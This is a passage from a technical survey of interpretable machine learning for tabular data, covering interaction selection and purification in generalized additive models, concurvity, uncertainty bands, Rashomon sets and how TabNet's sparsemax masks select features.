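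*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces TabDistill, a newer method that looks for interactions in a stronger model, TabPFN. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on many tables that predicts labels for new rows from labelled rows given as input, with no further training. Its pretraining tables were all synthetic. For each row, a program called SPEX hides various sets of features from TabPFN and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a compact formula to the results and extracts groups of two or three features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across the rows and passes the most frequent groups to an EBM.

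On 79 small datasets, Jia and colleagues ranked nine methods for selecting one to eight interactions. TabDistill's average rank was 3.5 on regression, against 4.6 for FAST, and 3.1 against 3.8 on classification. These ranks don't show how much the error fell. TabDistill could also choose groups of three features, while FAST was limited to pairs, and a function of three features can't be plotted on one heatmap. All the datasets had fewer than ten features, and so at most 36 pairs, so the method has yet to be tested on tables with many features, where choosing interactions is hardest.

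Di Cecco's experiments raise a more basic doubt about choosing interactions from an unrestricted model. He trained ordinary networks with a penalty on interactions and tracked which features kept theirs. Across four datasets and five random seeds, the size of a feature's interactions before the penalty predicted only weakly and inconsistently what the network retained. An interaction that is prominent in a flexible model may therefore be unnecessary in a restricted one. Di Cecco measured each feature's interactions as a whole, not individual pairs, so his results are a reason for caution about TabDistill but do not test it.

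### Dividing an effect between a pair and its features

Adding a pairwise surface makes the single-feature curves ambiguous. A function of x1 alone is also a function of x1 and x2 that doesn't depend on x2, so a pairwise term can absorb any part of a single-feature effect, also called a main effect. For example, moving the whole age curve into the age-and-temperature surface flattens the age graph without changing the model's predictions.

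Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose choosing the version in which each pairwise term contains only what its two features cannot explain separately. At any fixed value of x1, the term must then average to zero over x2, and vice versa, with each cell weighted by how common it is. The functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a function into such parts, has only one solution as long as the data distribution is not degenerate.

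Their purification algorithm works on any model made of step functions, including EBMs and boosted trees of depth two, and doesn't change the model's predictions. It treats the surface as a table, subtracts the weighted average of each row and adds it to the curve of the feature that labels the rows. It then does the same with the columns. Subtracting the column averages can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats both steps until every average is zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant.

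A model of x1 AND x2, where the two features are independent and each is 1 half the time, might put everything in the surface, with 1 in the cell (1,1) and 0 elsewhere. The row x1 = 1 averages 0.5, so 0.5 moves to the curve for x1, leaving −0.5 and +0.5 in that row. The columns then average −0.25 and +0.25, which move to the curve for x2. Centring the curve for x1 moves 0.25 into the constant. The model now has a constant of 0.25, main effects of ±0.25 for each feature, and a surface of +0.25 where the features agree and −0.25 where they differ. These four parts sum to 1 at (1,1) and to 0 in every other cell.

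The remaining surface is a scaled XOR pattern with its signs reversed. For x1 OR x2, purification gives the same main effects and the same surface with the opposite signs. On these data, AND and OR therefore differ only in the constant and in the sign of one XOR-like term.

The split also depends on the data. Keep the AND model exactly as it is, but suppose that x2 is now 1 in 90% of rows:

| Part of the model | x2 = 1 in 50% of rows | x2 = 1 in 90% of rows |
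|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| x1 curve at 0 and 1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.45, +0.45 |
| x2 curve at 0 and 1 | −0.25, +0.25 | −0.45, +0.05 |
| Surface at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | +0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.25 | +0.45, −0.05, −0.45, +0.05 |

Switching x1 on changes the output only when x2 is also on. Because x2 is now on in 90% of rows, the average effect of x1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The two features looked equally important in the first population, but in the second, x1's contribution has three times the standard deviation of x2's. Purification therefore makes the graphs unique only for a stated population. A hospital that takes over another hospital's model and purifies it on its own patients could get different graphs, even though the model's prediction for every patient stays the same.

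In boosted trees trained on California house prices, Lengerich and colleagues found that the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact. On the COMPAS data, many main effects read directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign from those in additive models, and purification brought the two sets of effects much closer together.

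GA2Ms have less of this problem because they fit the curves before the pairs. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification left the age curve almost unchanged. But it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function which appeared in many interactions. The shape of that curve near a value of 50 depended on which estimate of the data distribution the researchers used. Purified curves can also be more jagged than the originals, because purification moves noise that was hidden in the surfaces into the curves.

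GAMI-Net handles the problem during training by penalising the average product of each curve with the surfaces that share its feature. This reduces the overlap between the curve and the surfaces but doesn't remove it completely.

### What pairs add, and what they cost to read

In *BAM*, Koike (2026) ran the same EBM software with and without pairwise terms. The pairwise terms halved the error on hourly bicycle rentals, as one would expect where rush hours occur only on working days. They cut the error by 16% on California house prices and made almost no difference on the Adult data, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000.

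| Model | Bicycle rentals (RMSE) | California house prices (RMSE) | Wine quality (RMSE) | Adult income (AUC) | Diabetes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 141.9 | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
| EBM without pairs | 99.8 | 0.550 | 0.698 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM with 15 components | 66.0 | 0.589 | 0.721 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 0.462 | 0.667 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

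With pairwise terms, the EBM did slightly better than XGBoost on house prices, where XGBoost scored 0.469, but not on bicycle rentals, where XGBoost scored 40.6. XGBoost ran at its default settings, so tuning might have improved its results.

Lou and colleagues had also found, in 2013, that pairwise terms helped much more on some datasets than on others. Adding them cut the error rate in recognising letters from 17.8% to 8.6%, but on a physics dataset only from 28.8% to 28.2%. Averaged over ten datasets, their GA2Ms came close to the accuracy of random forests, which average many large decision trees.

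Both studies used many pairs. Lou and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 per model. Koike allowed five per feature, which he describes as the software's default, although the default in the EBM regressor's documentation is 0.9. Five per feature permits 65 of the 78 possible heatmaps for bicycle rentals, which have 13 features, and all 28 for house prices. The accuracy figures in the table are for these large models, and a version with three or four heatmaps might do worse.

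Koike's main objection is that practitioners can't make sense of the individual heatmaps or check them against what is known about the subject. GA2Ms count as transparent because anyone can plot their surfaces, but the surfaces that EBMs and NODE-GAM learn have irregular contours and sharp local jumps. His evidence is a set of EBM plots for 712 Titanic passengers, in which the curves for age and fare rise and fall without a clear trend. Lou and colleagues had called the heatmaps of their own model, which ranked web search results, intelligible to experts. Neither paper tested whether readers could understand the plots. The Titanic dataset is also so small that any flexible method would produce rough curves.

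Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), has no separate curves for single features and allows only one kind of surface. Each component is a single hill or valley, a two-dimensional Gaussian that can be wider on some sides than others. Eight numbers describe it: a height, two coordinates for the centre, an angle and four widths. BAM selects the features for each component, one per axis, by the same annealing as NODE-GAM's trees.

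The Titanic example has three components. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it a little for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, their contributions and the constant add up to a logit of about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. A historian could check each pattern against the record, which would be hard with a jagged surface.

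This simplicity lowers accuracy. Koike says that BAM is comparable to standard additive models and approaches GA2Ms. On bicycle rentals, BAM does far better than an EBM without pairs, but its error is a third larger than that of an EBM with pairs. On house prices, wine and Adult income, it does worse than the EBM without pairs, and on diabetes it does no better than logistic regression. Koike's claim holds better against NODE-GAM's additive version, which BAM narrowly beat on house prices.

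BAM is also harder to read than its individual components suggest. Being female matters in two of the three Titanic components, so readers have to combine them to see how the model uses sex. The components aren't purified, and different starting points lead to different solutions. Koike trained each model ten times and kept the one with the lowest training loss. He leaves open whether the components are identifiable, that is, whether the data determine them uniquely.

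### Is there a trade-off?

Several studies have concluded that interpretable models need not be less accurate. In *GAM(e) changer or not?* (2022), Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues compared five kinds of additive model with six standard ones on 12 datasets, mostly at default settings. In their summary, they reported "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. The largest gap in regression was on bicycle rentals, where the EBM's error was 0.060, 46% larger than XGBoost's 0.041, though they describe the scores as very close.

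The same group returned to the question in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* cites this study as strong evidence against the trade-off. It also reports that the study found no other additive model better than EBMs or IGANN, a neural additive model, in both accuracy and interpretability. Mathias Kraus, one of the group, had led the design of IGANN, so the comparison was not entirely independent.

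*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best in regression. No method was consistently best in classification. The study included no boosted ensembles or unrestricted networks, so it helps with choosing among interpretable models but can't show how much accuracy is lost by using one.

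Answering that requires a benchmark with strong competitors. *TabArena* (2025) is a public leaderboard that its maintainers keep up to date. They found that boosted trees were still strong, that deep networks had caught up when given more time and combined into ensembles, and that foundation models did best on smaller datasets. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026), which used TabArena's 51 datasets, lists the EBM among the methods TabArena evaluates, but no neural additive model.

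In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) directly compare additive models, boosted trees and foundation models on four collections of classification datasets, including a version of TabArena. They also compare most of these models on 119 regression datasets, measuring error relative to the spread of the labels.

| Model | CC-18 (accuracy) | TabArena-Lite (accuracy) | TALENT (accuracy) | BeyondArena (accuracy) | TALENT regression (error) |
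|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.479 |
| TICL3 (local linear rules) | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.515 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.849 | 0.866 | 0.799 | 0.824 | 0.537 |
| EBM | 0.840 | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.601 |
| NAM | 0.827 | 0.859 | 0.774 | 0.808 | not run |
| Logistic or ridge regression | 0.764 | 0.806 | 0.738 | 0.780 | 0.702 |

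In classification, the EBM roughly equals CatBoost on two collections and trails it by one and two percentage points on the others. NAMs trail the EBM on all four, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. The accuracy gap is clearer in regression, where the EBM's average error is 12% larger than CatBoost's and 25% larger than TabICLv2's. The classification runs used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset, which suits foundation models, so the gap may be smaller on large tables.

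On the regression datasets that Jia and colleagues drew from one repository, however, an EBM with four TabDistill interactions had a better average rank than XGBoost, though TabPFN ranked above both.

Results with Di Cecco's penalty suggest why additive models often lose so little accuracy. On California house prices, the penalty removed 91% of the interaction in a small network while the mean squared error rose only from 0.370 to about 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. Only a small part of what the network had learned about combinations of features mattered much for accuracy, and a GA2M with well-chosen pairs is meant to keep that part.

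An additive model sometimes matches the best alternative, so there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On average, though, additive models are less accurate, particularly in regression, and foundation models have widened the gap since 2022. These comparisons also classify models as interpretable by type. An EBM counts as interpretable whether it has no heatmaps or 65, so one that needs many pairwise terms to match the best alternative can count as evidence against a trade-off, even though those terms make it harder to read.

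### A readable rule for each row

Eisenberg and colleagues' TICL3 method uses TabICLv2 to produce a new linear rule for each row it predicts, instead of a single set of graphs for all rows.

Before any prediction, TabICLv2 estimates class probabilities for each training row without seeing that row's own label, and represents the row internally as a list of numbers. TICL3 fits one linear model to these probabilities across the whole dataset. For a new row, it finds the 400 training rows with the most similar representations and fits a second linear model to the first model's errors on those rows. It adds the coefficients of the two models to get the rule for the new row. A feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average value. The contributions and a baseline add up exactly to the score for each class, and TICL3 clips and rescales these scores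 into probabilities.

TICL3 trails TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points over the 386 classification evaluations and beats CatBoost in 266 of them. It is more accurate than the EBM and the NAM on all four collections. If accuracy and an exact sum of contributions were all that mattered, a GA2M would be hard to justify on small tables.

But the coefficients don't explain how TICL3 chose the neighbouring rows, and that choice matters. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76% of the time, and adding the correction from the neighbours raised this to 90%. TabICLv2 selects those neighbours using a representation that people can't interpret. As Eisenberg and colleagues point out, even a feature with a coefficient of zero may affect the prediction, because changing its value can change which rows TICL3 retrieves, and therefore the whole rule.

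Two variants of TICL3 were accurate but left many rows unexplained. Without the shared model, TICL3 was slightly more accurate on those ten datasets, but every coefficient was zero for 32% of rows. The prediction for those rows was in effect an average over the neighbours, with no feature-level explanation. A faster variant that blends rules fitted in advance was almost as accurate as the main version, but its explanations were all zero for 44% of rows in real data.

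Eisenberg and colleagues also tested the rules on synthetic data where they knew which features had produced each label. TICL3's coefficients scored an average of 0.54 at identifying those features, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was the highest average among the interpretable models tested, but LIME explanations of TabICLv2's predictions averaged about 0.71. They don't count LIME as a direct competitor because its scores aren't used to make the prediction.

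Someone auditing a GA2M can read its graphs before anyone uses the model, and can delete or redraw the one for asthma. TICL3 has no such graph. It creates a rule for each patient only when that patient arrives, and a small change in the patient's values can change which neighbours it uses and produce a noticeably different rule.

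## Why equally accurate additive models can explain data differently

The labels in a dataset constrain only the sum of an additive model's curves. If one curve changes and the others change to cancel it, the model's predictions on the data and its accuracy stay the same, but the graphs give a different explanation of the data.

The simplest change of this kind moves a constant from one curve to another, and centring the curves prevents it. Concurvity is more serious because it allows a whole function to move between curves.

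### Duplicated features

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ditschuneit and colleagues, 2023) defines concurvity as perfect when some functions g1 to gp, not all zero, and a constant c satisfy c + g1(x1) + ... + gp(xp) = 0 in every row. Adding any multiple of this sum to a fitted model then leaves every prediction unchanged.

A duplicated column is the plainest case. Suppose a table records the same temperature twice, so that x1 = x2 = x, and the label equals x. At least three models fit perfectly:

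| Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Prediction on the data | Prediction if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 | Model after deleting the x2 curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | x | 1 | x |
| 3x | −2x | x | 3 | 3x |
| 0.5x | 0.5x | x | 0.5 | 0.5x |

A reader would conclude from the first pair of graphs that the second column is irrelevant, from the next pair that a high value in it lowers the prediction, and from the last that the two columns matter equally. Testing on new rows can't distinguish the models as long as the columns still agree, because their predictions will match. Their predictions will differ if one thermometer fails, or if someone edits the models by deleting the same column's curve from each, as one might for asthma or race.

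The penalty used in training may determine which of these models is learned, since the data do not distinguish between them. A penalty on squared slopes is 1, 13 and 0.5 for the three models, so it favours the equal split. A penalty on absolute slopes is 1, 5 and 1, which rules out the cancelling pair but leaves the other two tied.

Features in real data are seldom exact copies of each other. When one is a close substitute for another, one way of splitting the effect between them fits the data best, but by so little that noise in the labels or the starting weights can outweigh the difference. Flexible curves make this worse because they can transform one feature to resemble another. Siems and colleagues drew Z from a normal distribution and used Z and |Z| as features. These have zero correlation, but a NAM can turn Z into |Z|, and theirs learned two curves whose outputs had a correlation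 of 0.92.

### Two accounts of seven features

Zhang and colleagues show how little accuracy can reveal about the right choice of features. They used a synthetic example by Kovács, in which X1, X2 and X3 are uniform between 0 and 1 and the rest follow these equations:

X4 = X2³ + X3² + noise

X5 = X3² + noise

X6 = X2² + X4² + noise

X7 = X1·X2 + noise

Y = 2·X1² + X5³ + 2·sin(X6) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the features and 0.5 in the label. Only X1, X5 and X6 appear in the equation for Y, so they are the "right" subset. But X5 is almost the square of X3, so a curve shaped like X3⁶ can replace X5³.

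Over five random seeds, NAMs had an average test error (RMSE) of 0.528 when trained on the right subset, 0.539 when trained on X1, X3 and X6, and 0.521 when trained on all seven features. Because of noise in the label, no model can have an expected error below 0.5. The errors for the two subsets differ by 0.011, about as much as results varied between seeds, but only the first subset gives a curve for X5 and only the second gives one for X3. An analyst choosing by test error would have kept all seven features, including four with no direct effect on the label.

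Zhang and colleagues picked these subsets by hand, so their experiment shows that competing explanations exist but doesn't measure how often training produces the wrong one. Siems and colleagues had earlier trained 20 NAMs on all seven features. They measured a feature's importance as the average distance of its curve from the curve's mean. In the best-fitting NAM, X4 and X2 ranked above X5, although neither X4 nor X2 appears in the equation for Y.

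### Penalising correlated curves

Siems and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the training loss. For p features, it is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of every pair of curves:

R = 2/(p(p−1)) · Σ |Corr(fi(xi), fj(xj))|, summed over all pairs i < j

Training then minimises the usual loss plus λR, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. R lies between 0 and 1 and can be computed on each batch of rows. It depends on the curves' outputs, not the raw features, so two correlated features incur no penalty if the model uses only one of them.

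R = 0 rules out concurvity within a model. To see why, suppose that some centred, uncorrelated curves add up to a constant. The covariance of that sum with any one curve is zero. Because the other curves are uncorrelated with that curve, this covariance equals the curve's own variance, so the curve must be flat. However, R = 0 doesn't make the model unique. If x1 and x2 are duplicate columns, putting the whole effect on either one leaves no correlated curves.

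The penalty works best when the model has far more flexibility than it needs. Siems and colleagues fitted a synthetic time series made of a daily and a weekly pattern, using 400 waves for each. Without the penalty, the two components contained rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out, and their correlation was −0.64. The penalty brought the correlation close to zero, while the error stayed below 0.005. A model with only a few waves also had uncorrelated components, but its error was 0.385.

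In another test, the label was X1, and X2 was either independent of X1, correlated with it at 0.9, or identical to it. The penalty changed little when the features were independent. At a correlation of 0.9, it made the NAM more likely to rely on X1, the feature that determined the label. When the features were identical, the NAM relied on one of them in each run, with neither favored over the other. On the seven-feature problem, the penalty lifted X5 into the top three alongside X1 and X6, though X2 was close behind, with an importance of 0.070 against 0.088. The share of variance explained fell from 80.8% to 79.3%.

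Siems and colleagues trained 60 NAMs with the penalty and 60 without it on California house prices. The curves for households and population largely cancelled each other without the penalty and were nearly flat with it. The curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other features, hardly changed. Importance scores generally varied less between runs with the penalty, but for latitude and longitude, and for bedrooms and households, they split into two clusters, with some runs putting the weight on one feature of the pair and some on the other. The graph of a single model is cleaner with the penalty, but it doesn't show that another run could put the weight on the other feature.

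The average test error rose by about 10%, from about $58,000 to $64,000. That increase is nearly as large as the 14% by which a NAM trailed an unrestricted network on the same data in Agarwal and colleagues' comparison, although Siems and colleagues say that prediction quality does not suffer significantly. On the Adult income data, the curves were almost uncorrelated even without the penalty, so it had little to correct.

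Zhang and colleagues object that uncorrelated curves can still be hard to interpret. They trained NAMs on the function

min(x1, x2) − 0.1x1 − 0.1x2

where x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. As the penalty grew, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other in a nonlinear way. This is possible because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. If x is symmetric around zero, x and x² are uncorrelated, although x determines x² completely. An appendix by Siems and colleagues shows the same thing for duplicated features.

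Zhang and colleagues also point out that each feature's individual effect slopes downward in this function while the joint term rises. This part of the example is less convincing, because the slopes depend on how one writes the function. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half the distance between them, so the same function equals

0.4x1 + 0.4x2 − 0.5|x1 − x2|

and now both individual effects slope upward. Without a rule for dividing joint effects, such as purification, neither version is the true one.

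The objection about dependence is still valid. Zhang and colleagues suggest a penalty that detects nonlinear as well as linear dependence. But when two features are duplicates, their curves can be independent only if one of them is flat, and the data can't determine which.

### The fitting method also matters

Fitting methods differ in the shapes they can fit and in how readily they spread an effect over several features. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, trained nine kinds of additive model on ten classification datasets. Four of the models had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866: EBMs, XGBoost with single-split trees, splines, and FLAM, which penalises differences between neighbouring values and so produces mostly flat curves.

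On the COMPAS data, splines and FLAM showed an effect of race on predicted reoffending, while a greedy version of the EBM showed almost none. Splines also showed predicted risk rising steeply with length of stay, whereas FLAM showed no effect. The three models were nearly equal in accuracy, with AUCs of 0.743 for splines, 0.742 for FLAM and 0.745 for the greedy EBM, and standard deviations of about 0.015 or more over five runs.

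The greedy EBM grows each new tree on the feature that reduces the error most. Trees on stronger features correlated with race can capture its modest effect before any tree is grown on race itself. The flat curve for race correctly shows that the model makes little direct use of race, but an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the predictions are unrelated to it. The ordinary EBM in the study grew trees on each feature in turn and showed a much larger effect for race. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that spread their effects over many features when the aim is to find bias. Their advice may not apply to current InterpretML releases, whose default training is partly greedy.

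Using fewer features may also hurt small groups. The greedy EBM's overall loss on COMPAS was only 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's, but its loss for Asian defendants was 6.5% higher. However, only 31 defendants were Asian, and the loss for the 11 Native American defendants was 2.3% lower. The Adult data give somewhat better evidence. The greedy model's loss on that dataset was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other".

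Chang and colleagues tested which methods recover the true curves by keeping the features of real datasets and generating new labels from additive models they had already fitted. Each method did best on labels from a model of its own kind. When a spline model generated the intensive-care labels, the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, but EBMs and XGBoost still learned a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. Doctors' treatment thresholds may still explain the similar jumps in the original data, but tree-based models can produce such jumps without them.

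The study concludes in favour of tree-based models, partly because they detect abrupt changes that splines smooth away. Its authors include Caruana, who helped to develop EBMs. The EBM scored 38 out of 100 for recovering the true curves in the worst case, compared with 35 for splines, 52 for XGBoost and 54 for FLAM.

Di Cecco compared several ways of building an additive model, including NAMs, backfitting with small networks, and ensembles of single-split trees, and reported that the methods that converged agreed on the shape functions. Agreement between such different methods is better evidence for a curve than agreement between repeated runs of one method, but it doesn't rule out an error they all share, such as one caused by a missing column.

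### Uncertainty bands

A band around each curve could show that the data leave the curve uncertain. Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023) developed the LA-NAM for this purpose in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*. It treats the network's weights as uncertain and approximates their distribution, given the data, by a bell curve around the trained values. The distribution, and therefore the band, is narrow where a small change in the weights would noticeably worsen the fit. Training also adjusts a separate penalty strength for each subnetwork, so that the model can switch off unneeded features.

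On MIMIC-III, the LA-NAM predicted deaths in intensive care better than a NAM (AUC 0.796 against 0.776), and its curves were smoother. On synthetic data, it gave a useless feature a flat curve, while the NAM fitted noise.

But the bands leave out the uncertainty that concurvity creates. To keep the computation manageable, Bouchiat and colleagues set the covariance between different subnetworks to zero. Each band therefore shows how much one curve could vary with the others held fixed, but under concurvity the curves vary together. In the duplicated-column example, with one slope for each copy, suppose the squared values of x sum to 1,000, and the noise and the prior on each slope have variance 1. The exact calculation gives each slope a standard deviation of 0.71, because the data determine only the sum of the slopes. With the covariance set to zero, the standard deviation is 0.03, which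 makes the band more than 20 times too narrow.

The LA-NAM may also drop a redundant feature. In the MIMIC-III model, it gave bicarbonate a flat curve because another blood measurement, the anion gap, carried the same information about risk. This leaves the model with fewer features and may be sensible for prediction, but a doctor who saw the flat line and its narrow band could wrongly conclude that bicarbonate is unrelated to death.

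Bouchiat and colleagues do compute some covariances between subnetworks later, to choose pairwise terms. They take a strong correlation between two subnetworks' output weights as a sign that the features may interact. Redundant features also produce a strong correlation, because increasing one feature's slope and decreasing the other's leaves the fit unchanged. The calculation might therefore be more useful as a warning about which curves can offset changes in each other.

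### Showing many models

Analysts can also examine the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best one, instead of putting a band around one model. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximate this set for additive models made of step functions. When the positions of the steps are fixed, each model is a list of step heights, and the lists whose loss is within 1% of the best form a convex region. Zhong and colleagues fit the largest ellipsoid they can inside this region. Finding an extreme case, or the acceptable model nearest to one that a user wants, is then a standard optimisation problem. Unlike the LA-NAM's bands, the ellipsoid allows the curves to change together.

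The method gives each feature a range of importance scores instead of a single score. In a diabetes dataset, glucose remained important even in the near-optimal model that relied on it least. Users can also ask for changes to a feature's curve. The curve for blood pressure had a jump near 60, and the program took 0.04 seconds to find a near-optimal model in which the curve only fell. When a user asked for the jump to be removed in a way that would have hurt the fit too much, the program returned the closest curve with an acceptable fit, which kept a small jump.

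Zhong and colleagues also examined a sharp dip near a PF ratio of 330 in the MIMIC-II data. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had a downward jump there, and some of the others jumped upward. The step covered only 0.012% of the rows, or about three patients, so its height barely affected the loss. With so few rows, it can't be the step that contains the many filled-in values of 332, so the result isn't evidence against the usual explanation of that better-known dip. The 7,012 figure measures only how much of the ellipsoid contains models with a downward jump, so it doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the dip is real.

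Zhang and colleagues consider showing experts several models the best compromise currently available. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that there are too many possible arrangements of steps for a person to take in, and suggest an interactive display. But if a doctor picks the curve that best fits medical knowledge, its medical plausibility is no longer evidence that the data support it.

### Marginal effects in a transformer

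In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025) aim to estimate each feature's marginal effect, which the data do determine. For a feature xk, this is E[y|xk], the average label among rows with a given value of xk. Their model, NAMformer, has a small network for each feature and a transformer that combines all the features. Its prediction is the sum of their outputs.

During training, the NAMformer randomly drops some of these terms. When only the curve for xk remains, it minimizes squared error by matching the marginal effect. But this almost never happens. In the simulations, each term had a 10% chance of being dropped. If the terms drop out independently in a model with eight features, a particular curve is the only term left in about nine out of every billion draws. In nearly all the others, the curve is fitted alongside other terms, which pulls it away from the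 marginal effect.

Thielmann and colleagues prove a bound on the error of each curve, but the bound divides by this tiny probability. They reduce the bound to twice the model's average loss by assuming a convenient distribution of the loss over the dropout patterns. This assumption implies that each feature alone predicts with at most twice the average loss, which is false for a weak feature in an accurate model.

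The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. On synthetic data generated from four curves and a strong interaction, the best NAMformer's curves explained an average of 92% of the variation in the true effects, compared with 65% for a NAM and 53% for an EBM. On California house prices, the NAMformer's mean squared error was 0.173, better than the EBM's 0.195 and the NAM's 0.306 but worse than XGBoost's 0.159.

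Even perfect marginal effects wouldn't explain the predictions the way a NAM's curves do, because they don't necessarily add up to the model's prediction. For the duplicated column, the marginal effect of each copy is x. These two graphs are uniquely determined, but they add up to 2x, twice the correct prediction, so the transformer would have to contribute −x, which has no graph.

### The model, the data and the causes

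A curve can describe how the model computes its predictions, which variables are associated in the data, or what would happen if somebody changed a feature. In the seven-feature example, these differ for X3. X3 has no effect on the prediction in the model that uses X1, X5 and X6, but it is associated with the label Y and would help predict it on its own. If the equations describe causes, changing X3 would change X5 and X4, then X6, and through them Y.

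The model with a curve for X3 doesn't give the causal effect of X3 either, because that curve stands in only for the path through X5, while the path through X4 and X6 appears in the curve for X6. Even the subset that is "right" for direct effects is unsuitable for someone who can control X3 and wants to know what changing it would achieve.

A feature's association with the outcome can also be measured in two ways. The marginal effect compares all rows that have different values of the feature, without adjusting for other differences between them. An additive model's curve is closer to a comparison between rows that are alike in the other features, so it depends on which features the table contains. If a column is duplicated, the second comparison is impossible because no two rows differ in one copy and match in the other. Thielmann and colleagues describe marginal effects as holding the other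 features constant, but their formula averages over the distribution of the other features at each value of xk.

To estimate a feature's causal effect on the label from such data, an analyst has to account for every variable that influences both. Adding those variables to a flexible model can reintroduce concurvity. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* considers an additive model with a deep network for the inputs of interest and a separate term for the other variables.

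This 2026 paper proves that if the network can reproduce the other variables' effect from its own inputs, the data do not determine how to divide that effect between the two terms. The estimate for the inputs of interest can then be off by any multiple of the shared part. A NAM's subnetwork takes only one column as input, so it has this problem only to the extent that the column predicts the other variables.

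Leaving those variables out avoids the ambiguity but lets the curve absorb their effects, as the asthma curve absorbed the effect of intensive care.

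## How TabNet selects features with sparse masks

In an additive model, each feature affects the prediction only through its own curve. TabNet's layers can combine features freely, so a set of such curves can't describe its whole computation. It is presented as interpretable because of its masks, which are the weights by which the network multiplies the features of each row.

*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2021; preprint 2019) describes a network designed to select features as a decision tree does. A tree test such as "is age at least 65?" uses one feature and ignores the rest. To do the same with ordinary network parts, a mask multiplies age by 1 and every other feature by 0. A linear layer computes C(age − 65) and C(65 − age) for some positive number C, and a ReLU turns the negative value into zero. One unit is therefore active for patients over 65 and the other for younger patients. A second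 mask can select temperature in the same way, and adding the results of both tests gives each region of the table its own score. A larger C makes the boundaries between regions sharper.

TabNet learns to compute the masks that a person sets by hand in this construction, and it computes new ones for every row. A tree tests the same feature first for every row, whereas TabNet's first mask can differ between rows. After annealing, each test in NODE-GAM uses the same single feature for every row.

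### One row through the decision steps

TabNet processes a row in a series of decision steps, usually between three and ten. Before the first step, an initial block of layers takes in all the features and produces a list of numbers, a[0]. Each step i then does the following:

1. The attentive transformer turns a[i−1] into one score per feature, and the scores into a mask M[i] whose weights sum to 1.
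2. The network multiplies the row's original features by the mask.
3. The feature transformer processes the masked features.
4. The network splits the result into two lists, d[i] and a[i]. The first goes towards the prediction, and the second goes to the next step's attentive transformer.

The attentive transformer has a single linear layer followed by batch normalization, which rescales each value using its mean and spread over a batch of rows. The feature transformer normally has four layers, two shared by all the steps and two specific to each step. In each of these four layers, half of the outputs act as gates that control how much of the other half passes through. Despite their names, neither block is a transformer of the kind used in language models.

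After the last step, the network sets the negative numbers in each d[i] to zero, adds the lists together, and applies a final linear layer to the total to get the prediction. The prediction is therefore a sum over steps, but each step's part can depend on several features at once.

### Sparsemax and the prior

The formula for the mask is

M[i] = sparsemax(P[i−1] · h(a[i−1]))

Here h is the linear layer with its normalization, and the prior P holds one factor per feature, which depends on how much earlier steps have used that feature.

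*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) introduced sparsemax, which subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero. It chooses the threshold so that the resulting weights sum to 1. For the scores 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax, the usual function for turning scores into weights, gives every feature some weight, however low its score. With sparsemax, a feature that scores at least 1 more than every other feature gets all the weight.

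The prior starts at 1 for every feature. After step i it is

P[i] = (γ − M[1]) · (γ − M[2]) · ... · (γ − M[i])

where γ is a setting, usually between 1 and 2. The table follows three features through two steps with γ = 1.5, assuming that the attentive transformer produces the same raw scores both times.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Softmax weight, for comparison | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
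| First mask (sparsemax) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Prior after the first step | 0.85 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Raw score times prior | 1.02 | 1.035 | 0.15 |
| Second mask | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 |

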